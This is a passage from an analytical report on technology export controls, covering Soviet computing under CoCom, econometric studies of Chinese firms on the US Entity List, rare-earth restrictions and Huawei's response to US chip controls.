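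On 30 December 1967 the Soviet leadership issued Resolution No. 1180-420, on the development and production of computers. Cappiello reads it as the Soviet Union's decision to give up on its own designs. Earlier that year Britain and France had wanted to license computer production to Czechoslovakia, and Washington agreed for fear that CoCom would otherwise collapse. On this reading, Soviet planners saw that Western technology was becoming easier to get and moved money from domestic research to foreign designs, which made their computer industry dependent on what the West chose to release. If Cappiello is right, the Western relaxation undermined Soviet indigenization more than the embargo had, and the episode is good historical evidence for Kooi's advice to sell freely to a rival in peacetime.

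A master's thesis needs corroboration before we give it that much weight. This one bases much of its account of the decision on Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, which is partly a memoir by a Soviet computer designer.

The dates are a problem for Cappiello's argument, because Soviet planners began to favour copying before the relaxation and settled on a model two years after it. By Cappiello's own account, Soviet officials had proposed copying the System/360's logical structure and commands in January 1967, and American diplomats were still arguing over the Czechoslovak licences that July. Levin, the engineer who ran the pilot project, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the national plan for 1966 already included a family of compatible computers, and that in January 1967 an official commission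 recommended reproducing a foreign model exactly. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, dates the decision to follow IBM even earlier, reporting that a senior official of the Academy of Sciences had leaked it almost exactly ten years before the article. The final choice of IBM over British and German alternatives came only in late 1969.

The text of the resolution, which the archive opened to researchers in 2025, is a bigger problem. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) rejects the common view that the resolution ordered a wind-down. Soviet factories were to build 4,291 computers in three years, nearly all of them Soviet models, and the value of output was to rise from 432 million roubles in 1968 to 758 million in 1970. By comparison, the government set aside 3 to 4 million roubles in foreign currency for samples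 of chipmaking equipment. But it also wanted licences for the best foreign peripheral devices and planned a new series of compatible machines, which in practice meant cloning the System/360.

The plan failed mostly for domestic reasons. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026), in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, trace it through Communist Party and ministry files. By June 1969 a party official was reporting that funding had reached little more than a third of the planned level. The historians think the leadership wanted the money for new oil and gas fields. One ministry was supposed to build twelve computer factories, but by March 1971 only three were close to completion and six had no money. The R-20 was one of the smaller machines in the IBM-compatible series, and in 1971 Soviet industry made five of the twenty it had planned. Six that reached customers the next year never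 went into service, because the makers shipped such machines without software. The R-20 also cost 50 percent more than an older Soviet computer that outperformed it.

Part of Cappiello's argument still holds. In 1966 Premier Alexei Kosygin told a party congress that buying foreign licences would save hundreds of millions of roubles in research, so the hope of access was already shaping policy before the resolution. Bodrova and colleagues also found a 1971 letter to Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in which the official who coordinated the socialist countries' joint computer programme complained that IBM was offering Czechoslovakia reconditioned System/360s at a quarter of their original price. Western sales were thus competing with the bloc's own series, which is how a leading supplier keeps competitors out in Park's model.

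The Soviet Union cloned IBM's machines partly because it could not buy what it wanted. Levin recalls that talks about licences from ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany failed because the Soviet Union lacked foreign currency and its relations with the West were unstable. He adds that the American embargo kept IBM itself out of the Soviet market. Levin preferred the System/360 from the start and has a decision to defend, but the embargo's effect on IBM is not in dispute. The National Academies panel thought that reliance on outdated Western designs may have widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computing. If so, both access to Western technology and denial of it contributed to the lag. The episode shows that a badly run industry can fail whether controls are tight or loose, but not that loosening controls destroys a rival's industry.

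### How much delay the controls bought

American officials and scholars produced several estimates of the Soviet lag, and they do not agree.

| Date | Estimate | Role of the controls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work: an American lead of two to five years in electronics | Contributed to the lead | *Hard Then, Harder Now* |
| 1981 | The economist Philip Hanson: no figure | "Probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capability, because they helped to delay progress | *Hard Then, Harder Now* |
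| Mid-1980s | US Defense Department: the lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years to 4–6 in a decade | Soviet acquisition got round them | *Hard Then, Harder Now* |
| 1986 | CIA: a gap of eight to nine years in semiconductors | Only "possibly" a factor | Merton |
| 1987 | Expert panel: an average lag of 5 to 10 years in most dual-use technology, not closing | Necessary, but easy to overrate | National Academies |

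Mountain's figure of two to five years in 1978 is hard to reconcile with the Defense Department's belief that the lead had been ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s. The department's later figure of four to six years is about half of what the CIA estimated for much the same industry. Some of the estimators also had a stake in the answer. Mountain had run the controls, and the Defense Department wanted stricter enforcement, so it had reason to stress how much Soviet collectors had gained. By contrast, James Noren, a CIA economist, wrote in 2001 that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about export controls, because allies often did not join them and the Soviet Union usually found substitutes within its own bloc.

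Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show how much of it the controls caused. That would require knowing how the Soviet Union would have done if it had been free to buy, and the goods the West did sell provide some indirect evidence. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, and Merton cites a 1975 survey in which 85 per cent of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand on tracing paper. Hanson found that the chemical industry, which imported a great deal of Western plant, came to depend on it and did not learn to build its own. Managers there made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and the number of turns. If industries with plenty of access also lagged, the controls can't explain most of the lag in industries without it.

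The controls' effect on the Soviet military is less clear. The best evidence that they hurt may be how hard Soviet diplomats lobbied against them. But the armed forces had priority for equipment and scientists, and in many categories the weapons they fielded were as modern as the West's. Hanson's judgment that the controls "probably" delayed particular military technologies seems about right, though the delay was too small or too well hidden for anyone to measure reliably.

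### Propellers and a pipeline

Two episodes from the 1980s show when the controls were most and least justified. In the first, Toshiba Machine of Japan sold the Soviet Union several large milling machines, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, supplied the numerical controls and software. Soviet yards used them to make quieter propellers, and NATO found Soviet submarines harder to track. Norwegian paperwork described the goods as spare parts for a civilian facility, and Japan's trade ministry registered the machines as older, uncontrolled models. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of the rules.

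Merton values the sale at $17 million and says it came to light in 1982. That date must be wrong, since the suppliers were still updating the software in 1984, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* dates the American discovery to 1987. Congress responded in 1988 by barring both companies from the American market for three years.

The best-known estimate of the damage is $30 billion. Merton shows that it rested mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet, and calls that claim hyperbolic. Marks cites a lower estimate of up to $8 billion for new ways of tracking submarines underwater. Neither estimate allows for the possibility that Soviet yards would have found another way to make quiet propellers a few years later. But even a tenth of the lower estimate, $800 million, would be almost fifty times what the machines sold for. The sale was therefore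 worth stopping on any plausible estimate, and the machines were the kind of keystone equipment the Bucy Report described.

Western European governments were working with Moscow on a gas pipeline, to Washington's dismay. When Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and then extended them to European companies. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, whose country was already losing jobs, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." France's foreign minister accused the United States of declaring economic war on its allies. European governments told their companies to ignore Washington and fulfil their Soviet contracts, which left the Soviet Union "virtually unaffected", in a phrase Lind and Mastanduno quote.

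The Soviet Union hardly needed to respond to the sanctions, because the Europeans responded for it. The sanctions clearly failed Schelling's test, since they denied the Soviet Union almost nothing and drew the United States into a serious quarrel inside NATO.

### Did the controls make the Soviet Union arm, or turn inward?

There is some evidence for this view. The Soviet Union built a large bureaucracy to collect Western technology, and the Military-Industrial Commission, which directed the effort, expected to satisfy more requests in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s. According to a 1975 study by the economist Marshall Goldman, cited by Cappiello, when the United States withheld a material such as titanium, Soviet industry found substitutes or local supplies at a higher price. Soviet military designers opposed foreign models as a security risk and a disgrace, and after 1967 they continued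 their own projects in greater secrecy. The 1967 resolution planned dozens of new plants, partly because the defence industry needed better computers.

However, much of the Soviet inclination towards self-sufficiency was older than CoCom. Stalin had already kept the Soviet bloc out of the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. The Soviet economy also opened up while CoCom was operating. In the 1970s imported technology took an estimated 10 to 12 per cent of Soviet investment, and the hard-currency trade deficit grew from $109 million in 1968 to over $6.2 billion in 1975. Détente and looser controls made some of this possible, but a leadership bent on autarky would not have used the opportunity so eagerly.

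Archival research supports the same conclusion. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) traces the turn to IBM designs to a growing lag, rivalry between ministries and leaders who did not grasp how much computers mattered. Bodrova and colleagues add that Soviet machines were incompatible and that reports from abroad alarmed the party. The president of the Academy of Sciences put Soviet computer output at 1/22 of the American level. These historians do not give Western export controls as one of the main reasons for the turn.

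On arms, the evidence for provocation is even weaker. Defence projects had top priority in Soviet research whether controls were tight or loose, and by some estimates more than half of civilian scientists worked on military projects. The 1991 National Academies panel found no overall change in the Soviet effort to collect military technology during the late 1980s, when controls were easing. In the worked example, a state that puts a very high value on having its own capacity builds that capacity regardless of what the sender does. On military technology, the Soviet Union looks like such a state. Its R₀ was already very large, so CoCom is unlikely to have added much.

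The controls presumably provoked some of the Soviet spying and some of the work on expensive substitutes, which would have been unnecessary if the Soviet Union had been free to buy the technology. But nothing here supports the stronger claim that the embargo drove the Soviet arms build-up.

### Three lessons, and a reply

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom. Controls that start narrow tend to expand, which makes them harder to enforce and tempts suppliers to defect. The target gets much of the technology anyway. Controls also set allies against one another, even when they share a nearby enemy.

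The pipeline and Toshiba cases support the lesson about allies, and the Farewell papers support the one about leaks. The lesson about spreading needs qualifying. CoCom's lists expanded when the superpowers were at odds and contracted when relations improved, so a sender should expect its list to grow after a crisis rather than steadily. Exceptions reached the thousands during détente, when members were least worried, so enforcement was not worst when the list was longest.

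Others think the controls worked. Marks argues that they played a critical role in the Western victory, and Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", despite the smuggling they describe. Marks points to how backward Russia looked to visitors after 1989, but central planning alone could have caused that, as the photocopiers suggest. A more modest argument for CoCom is stronger. The West kept its lead until the end, the controls probably helped in a few important areas, and they cost members little because trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10 per cent of members' trade.

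Much of the disagreement is about what CoCom was for. For four decades it failed to stop the Soviet Union from being a military rival, but it sometimes kept particular machines out of Soviet factories for a few extra years.

### How China differs

The Soviet Union was bad at using the foreign technology it obtained. A Soviet manager's job depended on meeting a quota, and installing new equipment put the quota at risk. Chinese companies face competitors, and many have shown that they can absorb foreign technology and improve on it. Lind and Mastanduno note that China supplies 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and about the same share of lithium-ion batteries. But China built those industries with foreign expertise and money, so they show how well it learns when it has access. Chipmaking is a harder test. SMIC has made seven- and five-nanometre chips on older lithography machines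 than its foreign rivals use, but it gets far fewer usable chips from each batch.

Chinese firms can also hire people whom the Soviet Union had little hope of recruiting. Galeev and Sastry point to specialists from ASML and TSMC. Such hires matter because much of the important knowledge in chipmaking is in engineers' heads.

A substitute needs customers to pay for itself. Soviet-made computers rarely left the bloc, and Bulgaria's computer plants, equipped with Western machinery, sold almost everything to the Soviet Union. Chinese manufacturers, by contrast, have a huge home market and sell all over the world. If Clayton and colleagues are right that a home product improves as more firms use it, a Chinese substitute should improve much faster than a Soviet one could.

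The Soviet record is a poor guide to how much of a response today's controls will provoke, because Soviet industry turned a great deal of effort into very little. The embargo could hardly have produced a rival computer industry even if Soviet leaders had wanted it to. A government with China's factories and engineers can get much more from the same effort. The withheld chips are also worth more to such a country than they were to the Soviet Union, because it would put them to good use instead of leaving them in crates.

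The Soviet Union also had less power to retaliate than China does. It could offer or withhold contracts and some raw materials, but most of CoCom's members could do without its trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which the United States needs for its chip controls to work. It also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and several other minerals. Soviet officials could benefit from quarrels between Washington and its allies, as they did over the pipeline, but they had little power to start one. Beijing has that power, and has warned South Korea that companies selling American military contractors equipment made with Chinese rare earths could lose their supply.

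## Statistical studies of firms hit by export controls

Chinese planners' papers are still closed to researchers, but economists have used companies' customs declarations, patent applications and accounts to estimate R₀ for particular groups of firms. Their results seem to conflict. Some find that Chinese firms invent more after a control, some find that they invent less, and one pair finds no change in research spending. Much of the conflict arises because the studies differ in which firms they count as hit and what they count as invention.

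### The 2007 rule

The cleanest case is the American rule of 2007 on goods bound for military use in China, because officials proposed a long list of goods and then shortened it. The physical goods in the 2006 draft fall under 77 customs codes, and the final rule kept 59 of them. (The official count, which fell from 47 categories to 31, also includes software and technical know-how.) *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported goods under any of the 59 codes before 2007 with firms that had imported goods under some of the other 18 but none of the 59.

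The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the firms that lost access went from 20 patent applications a year to 35, while the comparison firms went from 20 to 30. The comparison firms' growth suggests that the others would also have reached 30 without the rule, so the estimate of R₀ is 30 and the estimated provocation is 5 applications a year rather than the full increase of 15.

This works only if both groups would have grown by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can test that directly, but economists can check whether the groups were already diverging. Liu and colleagues found no such divergence in research and development (R&D) or patenting before 2007. They also compared firms in the same county and year, to rule out local government support as an explanation, and allowed for differences in how fast firms had been growing and patenting. The table gives their main results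 as changes relative to the comparison group.

| Activity | Share of firms doing it before 2007 | Change in share | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importers buying controlled goods from the US | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Importers buying controlled goods from any country | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Importers spending on R&D | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Importers applying for any patent | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
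| Importers applying for patents related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
| Domestic suppliers applying for patents related to controlled goods | 2% | +4.4 points | +361% |

The rule sharply reduced the importers' purchases from the United States, and other countries did not make up the difference. The importers' patents in fields unrelated to the controlled goods also rose, by 41.6 per cent, so they were doing more than copying what they had lost. Their Chinese suppliers' patents rose only in the controlled technologies. This fits Park's model, in which a ban gives a second-best supplier a reason to upgrade, though the economists could not see who paid for the work.

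The percentages make the response sound larger than it was, because most of these firms hardly patented at all. On the economists' scale, which compresses large counts, the 41.3 per cent increase is about one extra application per importer every ten years. The 361 per cent increase for suppliers is a rise from about two related applications a year per hundred firms to about nine.

Some results are also more robust than others. When the economists paired each affected importer with a near-identical unaffected one, the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, though the rise in patents was. With a variant of the method that reweights the comparison firms to match the affected importers' earlier path, the estimates stayed positive and about as large, but most were less precise because the sample was smaller. The increase in importers' patents related to the controlled goods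 held up in every version.

The supplier result needs more caution. The tax invoices that show who supplied whom begin in 2014, so the economists used the 2014 network to stand in for the one before 2007. A firm that won its customers after the rule by inventing a good substitute would count as having supplied them before it. Including such firms would exaggerate the rule's effect on existing suppliers.

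A deeper worry is that American officials chose the 59 codes mainly for their military usefulness. If Beijing was going to push hardest in militarily useful technologies after 2007, firms in those fields would have pulled ahead without any rule. The absence of drift before 2007 makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. The affected importers did more research, but their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison firms. The economists leave open whether the new patents made anyone more productive.

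### Companies on the Entity List shrink

American officials choose each company on the Entity List by name, whereas the 2007 rule applied to many importers they had not singled out. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 listed Chinese companies with similar companies that were never listed or had not yet been listed, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. Listing cut revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and total assets by 36 per cent. Revenue was down 35 per cent after one year and 82 per cent after five, although only companies listed before 2020 have a five-year record.

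The companies' solvency, roughly the share of their assets not financed by debt, did not change significantly. Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing makes companies smaller but does not, on average, put them out of business. That conclusion partly results from how the sample was chosen. It includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after their listing, so it leaves out those that closed quickly or stopped publishing accounts.

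The revenue figure may also overstate the damage to China. The economists could not observe whether listed companies moved business to new, related firms that were not on the list. Sales moved this way would look like losses, even though the same people might be making the same products under another name.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, found a much smaller loss of assets, about 6 per cent. They looked mainly at the first year after listing, whereas most of the damage in the other study came later. They also studied only companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, and counted a company as hit if the list named any part of its group. Many of these companies may therefore still have been able to buy American goods.

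### Do they invent more?

Companies that lose sales to export controls can still do more research. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) found that being added to the list raised both patent applications and R&D at publicly traded companies between 2017 and 2022, mainly where competition was intense and costs were high. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) also found increases, especially in invention patents, the most demanding kind. That paper is a very preliminary draft, and only 46 of the companies in its sample were added to the Entity List while trading on a mainland exchange.

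Hayakawa and Yang suspect that part of the apparent increase in research effort comes from how it is measured. Economists often divide R&D spending by assets. If a company spends 5 on research and its assets fall from 100 to 94, the ratio rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent with no change in spending. When Hayakawa and Yang analysed assets and R&D spending separately, they found that assets fell and R&D spending did not change significantly. With a different estimator, the fall in assets was not significant either. The measurement problem is a good reason to distrust the ratio, but it can't explain why other economists find more patents.

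Some of the money for research may have come from the state. In their data, government subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23 per cent in the year of listing. The rise was concentrated among companies whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial, while companies with case-by-case review built up their inventories instead. If a company's own funds were shrinking, the subsidy may have kept steady research spending that would otherwise have fallen. In that case the flat R&D figure conceals a response by the state, of the kind Kooi's theory predicts when a government values a company's survival more than its owners do.

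By contrast, the largest study of patents found that companies applied for fewer after being listed. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared 182 Entity List companies in a worldwide patent database with companies in the same sector that had similar patent records. After listing, the Entity List companies' patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent relative to the others. Weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it gives a fall of 14.0 per cent.

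Companies that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. Those without American partners patented, if anything, more often than before. Between 2002 and 2012, American collaborators contributed to about 6 per cent of the patents that Chinese applicants won at home and 33 per cent of those they won through the American, European and international systems. After they were listed, companies worked with fewer American inventors and with more from advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea.

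This may explain why the effect differed from that of the 2007 rule. That rule took away machines and components, which a firm can try to replace through its own research, whereas listing also drove away research collaborators. Controls on goods may therefore provoke invention, while the loss of collaborators may suppress it. But Cao and colleagues cannot attribute the loss of partners to the Entity List alone, because from 2018 the US Justice Department was also running the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that may have frightened American inventors away from the same companies.

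The two teams also counted patents differently. Liu and colleagues counted applications at China's own patent office, including those for utility models, a lesser kind of patent that usually protects small improvements. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, each once, wherever the company first filed. The difference matters because Chinese officials rewarded filing for its own sake. CSIS's *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?* describes a national strategy for 2011 to 2020 that equated patents with innovation and called for incentives to produce more of them, which led to many awards for minor design changes. According to China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026), patent totals also reflect government incentives and companies' export plans.

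To guard against this, Liu and colleagues checked invention patents that the office later granted. These also rose, so the 2007 response was more than paperwork. There is weaker evidence that the extra patents are worth much for companies on the Entity List.

The studies also cover different lengths of time, so an early fall in patenting and a later rise could both be real. Cao and colleagues left out applications filed after 2019, and the United States greatly expanded its listing of Chinese companies only in 2018, so they observed many companies for just a year or two. Importers hit by the 2007 rule kept up their higher patenting for at least six years. Albertson and colleagues found that companies' intangible assets, which include patents, dropped sharply after listing and began to recover in the fourth and fifth years. They suggest that new patents may explain the recovery.

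### How American officials choose their targets

American officials chose the companies on the Entity List, and every study of the list has to account for this. In the data of Liu, Ruan and Zheng, companies on the list averaged 32 patent applications a year and had 23 per cent of their staff in research, while other stock-exchange companies averaged 16 applications and had 12 per cent of their staff in research. Simply comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the list with the reasons companies were put on it.

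Economists reduce the problem by matching each company with others that looked similar beforehand. Hayakawa and Yang estimated how likely each company was to be listed, and found that productive companies with large subsidies were the most likely. They then compared companies with about the same likelihood. But officials may have acted on intelligence about things that don't appear in a company's accounts, such as a promising chip project for the army. A company with such a project would have done more research anyway, and economists using matching would wrongly attribute the increase to the list. This bias would exaggerate any increase in invention that studies find, so the true fall in patents may be larger than Cao and colleagues estimated.

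Averages also obscure differences between firms. The list includes Huawei, which is far bigger than almost any other company on it, and small firms little known outside their industry.

### Gains at the suppliers

If a listed company replaces American components with Chinese ones, Chinese suppliers gain business. Investors seem to have expected this. Liu, Ruan and Zheng tracked share prices from five trading days before each listing announcement to five days after. American suppliers of the newly listed companies lost value relative to the market, while Chinese suppliers gained. The Chinese suppliers later reported higher profits, and firms in their industries did more research and hired more people. The American suppliers' profits fell, and their new patents were worth less.

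Cao and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern. Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to the listed companies' fields patented modestly more, while firms in fields that depend on those companies' technology patented less.

The two teams reached different results for unlisted Chinese firms that were similar to the listed ones. Cao and colleagues studied firms that patent in the same field as listed firms and found a small decline. Liu, Ruan and Zheng studied 491 firms that had imported the same products from the United States as listed firms and found more R&D and more patents. Both results may be right. A firm that relies on the same American goods has reason to prepare for its own listing, whereas a firm in the same field may mainly lose contact with American researchers.

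Chinese chipmakers could also buy from other countries, an alternative that the importers of 2007 mostly lacked. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, examines four rounds of American chip controls between 2020 and 2023. American chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2 per cent on average, or about $11.45 billion a year. The European Union's rose by 139 per cent. Part of the increase may have been stockpiling ahead of the Dutch and Japanese controls. A factory that can get a foreign machine has less need of a Chinese one, so weak cooperation among the countries imposing controls may make the controls less provocative, but also less effective at denying technology.

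| Study | Companies studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods under the 2007 rule, and their suppliers, to 2013 | More R&D and patents; sharp rise in suppliers' related patents |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 companies on the Entity List | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Stock-exchange companies linked to the list, 2015–2022 | R&D unchanged, assets down 6%, subsidies up 23% |
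| Zhang and colleagues | Stock-exchange companies on the list, 2017–2022 | More R&D and patents |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Companies on the list, importers of the same goods, and suppliers in both countries | More R&D and patents in China; losses at American suppliers |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 companies on the list, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment 33%, assets 36%; solvency unchanged |

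In terms of Schelling's test, much of the denial, D, appears in the accounts of listed companies, and much of the rebuilding, B, appears in their suppliers' patents. Economists who study only the listed companies will therefore tend to think the controls work, while those who study only suppliers will tend to think they backfire. Nobody has yet measured both effects in the same units. A supplier's new patent may be worth much less than the sales a listed company lost, or it may lead to a new industry.

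All these comparisons also miss any response that affects listed and unlisted companies equally. If Beijing answered a control by putting more money into its chip funds, and research rose by a fifth at both groups of companies, a comparison would find no difference between them even though the control had provoked a large response. The 2022 chip controls alarmed the whole Chinese government, so the response these studies miss could be larger than any they measure.

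### Rare earths and cotton

China has imposed export controls as well as faced them. In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, it tightened its limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and catalysts. China was then almost the only seller of most of them. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that world prices rose by 10 to 45 times and stayed high for about five years. China relaxed the limits in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

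The economists ranked industries by how much they depended on each metal and how hard it was to replace. Outside China, the more dependent industries produced a surge of patents on ways to use less of the metals or do without them. Carmakers including Toyota and Honda had announced such efforts as early as 2010. The dependent industries' exports also grew faster. An industry one standard deviation more dependent than average gained an extra 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year between 2010 and 2018, or about 3 per cent over the period. In China, where the metals stayed plentiful, dependent industries saw no similar export growth, and their productivity fell relative to other industries.

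Alfaro and colleagues attribute this to how hard rare earths are to replace. When the price of such an input jumps, manufacturers cut their use of it by proportionally less than the price has risen, so it takes up a larger share of their costs. Inventions that save the input then become more profitable. In their model, China would have gained a great deal from its restrictions if technology had not changed. When foreign firms can invent, most of that gain disappears, and so do most of the losses abroad.

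This supports the idea that denial can provoke invention, and shows that the invention need not be a domestic copy of the denied product. The counterpart in AI would be developers learning to train good models with fewer chips. But foreign firms had advantages over Chinese chipmakers. They could still buy rare earths at a high price, many were already world leaders in their industries, and they often had to save only tiny quantities.

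Cotton spinning in the French Empire during the Napoleonic Wars is a better match for China's chip industry, because it was further behind the leader. Britain led the world in mechanised spinning, and the wars of 1803 to 1815 disrupted its trade with the Empire more in some regions than in others. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, found that the regions that happened to be better protected from British goods added more mechanised spinning capacity. They kept an advantage in spinning after the wars, and their industry produced more per head until the second half of the nineteenth century. An earlier version, Juhász (2014), also found that in 1850 France and Belgium still had larger spinning industries than continental neighbours that had gone without protection.

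French spinners benefited from the absence of a better competitor, and an American ban on chip sales gives Chinese suppliers the same benefit. But cotton spinning is far simpler than chipmaking, and a protected industry can only catch up if it can get the machines or learn to build them. In an American Economic Association summary of the research, Juhász warns against drawing modern lessons too quickly, because multinational companies now move technology and people around the world much more easily. That caution applies less to a country whose rivals are deliberately restricting those transfers.

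### A trend that began before the controls

Chinese innovation was becoming less dependent on the United States long before the Entity List had much effect. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, traced the science behind 6.4 million Chinese patents by matching scientific phrases in each patent to earlier papers that used the same phrases. They did not rely on citations because Chinese patents tend to cite papers in Chinese. Chinese papers' share of these matches rose from 1 per cent in 2000 to 26 per cent in 2025, while American papers' share fell from 32 to 17 per cent. The Chinese share overtook the American one in 2021.

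Albertson and colleagues count no more than 25 Chinese firms added to the US Entity List in any year before 2018, and an average of about 140 a year since. Three years of faster listing cannot explain a shift that took two decades. The 2007 rule may have contributed, but it covered a narrow range of goods, and the shift occurred in nearly every field the US government considers critical. China's growing research budget and the many Chinese scientists who trained at Western universities are more likely causes.

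One weakness of the measure is that two documents can share a phrase even if the inventor never read the paper. China also publishes far more papers than it did in 2000, so almost any phrase is now more likely to appear in a Chinese one. Chen and Esposito partly deal with this by asking which country used each phrase first. Among phrases more than ten years old, the United States originated 41 per cent and China 3 per cent, and those shares have barely changed. Among newer phrases, China's share rose from 7 to 46 per cent, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 per cent. Chinese inventors still rely on old American ideas, but export controls cannot restrict those because they are already published.

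Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, agree that Chinese patents now draw much less on overseas knowledge, but they also find that the patents have become narrower and less innovative. Inventors who draw mostly on domestic work may be leading their field or losing touch with it, and both could be happening in different parts of China's economy.

The trend means that R₀ was rising throughout, so estimates of provocation have to account for it. The difference-in-differences studies do this as long as the trend affected the treated and comparison groups equally, but simple before-and-after comparisons of Chinese technology do not. The trend is also weaker evidence about factories than about laboratories. By 2025 Chinese semiconductor patents had more links to Chinese papers than to American ones, yet the jump in European and Japanese equipment sales shows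 how much Chinese chipmakers still wanted foreign machines.

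## A company case study: Huawei since 2019

Comparing groups of firms shows little about how a single company replaces lost suppliers. Huawei has gone through most of that process, and its financial accounts and products record many of the steps. The case begins with ZTE, a smaller Chinese company, a year before the United States put Huawei on its Entity List.

### ZTE's three months

ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. American officials had put it on the Entity List in 2016, but Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* notes that they also issued a temporary licence for some exports to it. In April 2018 the Commerce Department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years.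 ZTE relied on American chips, and within a month it announced that its main operations had stopped.

President Donald Trump then intervened during trade talks with Beijing. ZTE agreed in June to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replace its board, and the department lifted the ban in July.

The reprieve probably did little to make planners in Beijing expect less denial. The ban and rescue showed that an American department could halt a large Chinese company in weeks and that the company's survival depended on the president's wishes. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* calls the ZTE ban and Huawei's listing a landmark for Chinese national security officials. Chip self-sufficiency had been an industrial policy goal in Beijing for years, and after 2018 it became a national security priority as well.

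Companies drew similar conclusions. By 2021 the memory-chip maker YMTC had kept more than 800 people working full time for two years on removing American products from its supply chain. It also studied where American toolmakers bought their parts, and set out to buy directly from the toolmakers' foreign suppliers.

### From the listing to the collapse in phones

In late 2018 Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7-nanometre processors. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, designed the processors for Huawei's phones, and TSMC made them. Huawei also bought about $11 billion of parts from American companies that year.

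The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the May 2019 listing mainly with a 13-count indictment that accused Huawei of supplying Iran with American goods and banking services without a licence and of obstructing the authorities. According to CSIS, officials' concerns then widened from Huawei's 5G networks to its evasion of the controls, and eventually to its chip design and manufacturing in general. This made relief harder to obtain, because a company can settle a criminal case, as ZTE did, but cannot settle an objection to its technical ability.

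The listing alone did Huawei limited harm. Intel, Qualcomm and others kept selling it many chips made outside the United States, which the rules did not yet cover. Huawei also replaced American chips with ones designed by HiSilicon and made in foreign factories. People in the industry told CSIS that American suppliers were losing more sales to these replacements than to the ban itself. In the US Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, complained of Huawei's "indigenization effort", which was "still dependent on U.S. technologies".

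Part of Huawei's effort predated the listing, so the provocation Ross described does not explain all of it. Huawei founded HiSilicon in 2004. The day after the listing took effect, HiSilicon's president, He Tingbo, told staff in a letter that the company had spent years developing backup chips in case American supplies ever stopped. The listing brought those chips into use and may have sped up the rest of the effort, but Huawei had already paid for much of the design work.

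The May 2020 extension of the foreign direct product rule covered chips that HiSilicon designed, but gave foreign factories 120 days to deliver those already in production. Huawei built a large stockpile from these deliveries and from chips that other companies designed and made abroad, which it could still buy. In August, the US Commerce Department extended the rule to any foreign chip made with American technology and destined for Huawei (*Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, 2020). It also brought the number of listed affiliates to 152 and ended a temporary licence that had softened the original listing.

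After that, Huawei depended largely on its stockpile and on what American officials chose to license. They licensed a good deal, though mostly less advanced chips. CSIS cites a Reuters analysis that counted 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for Huawei's suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

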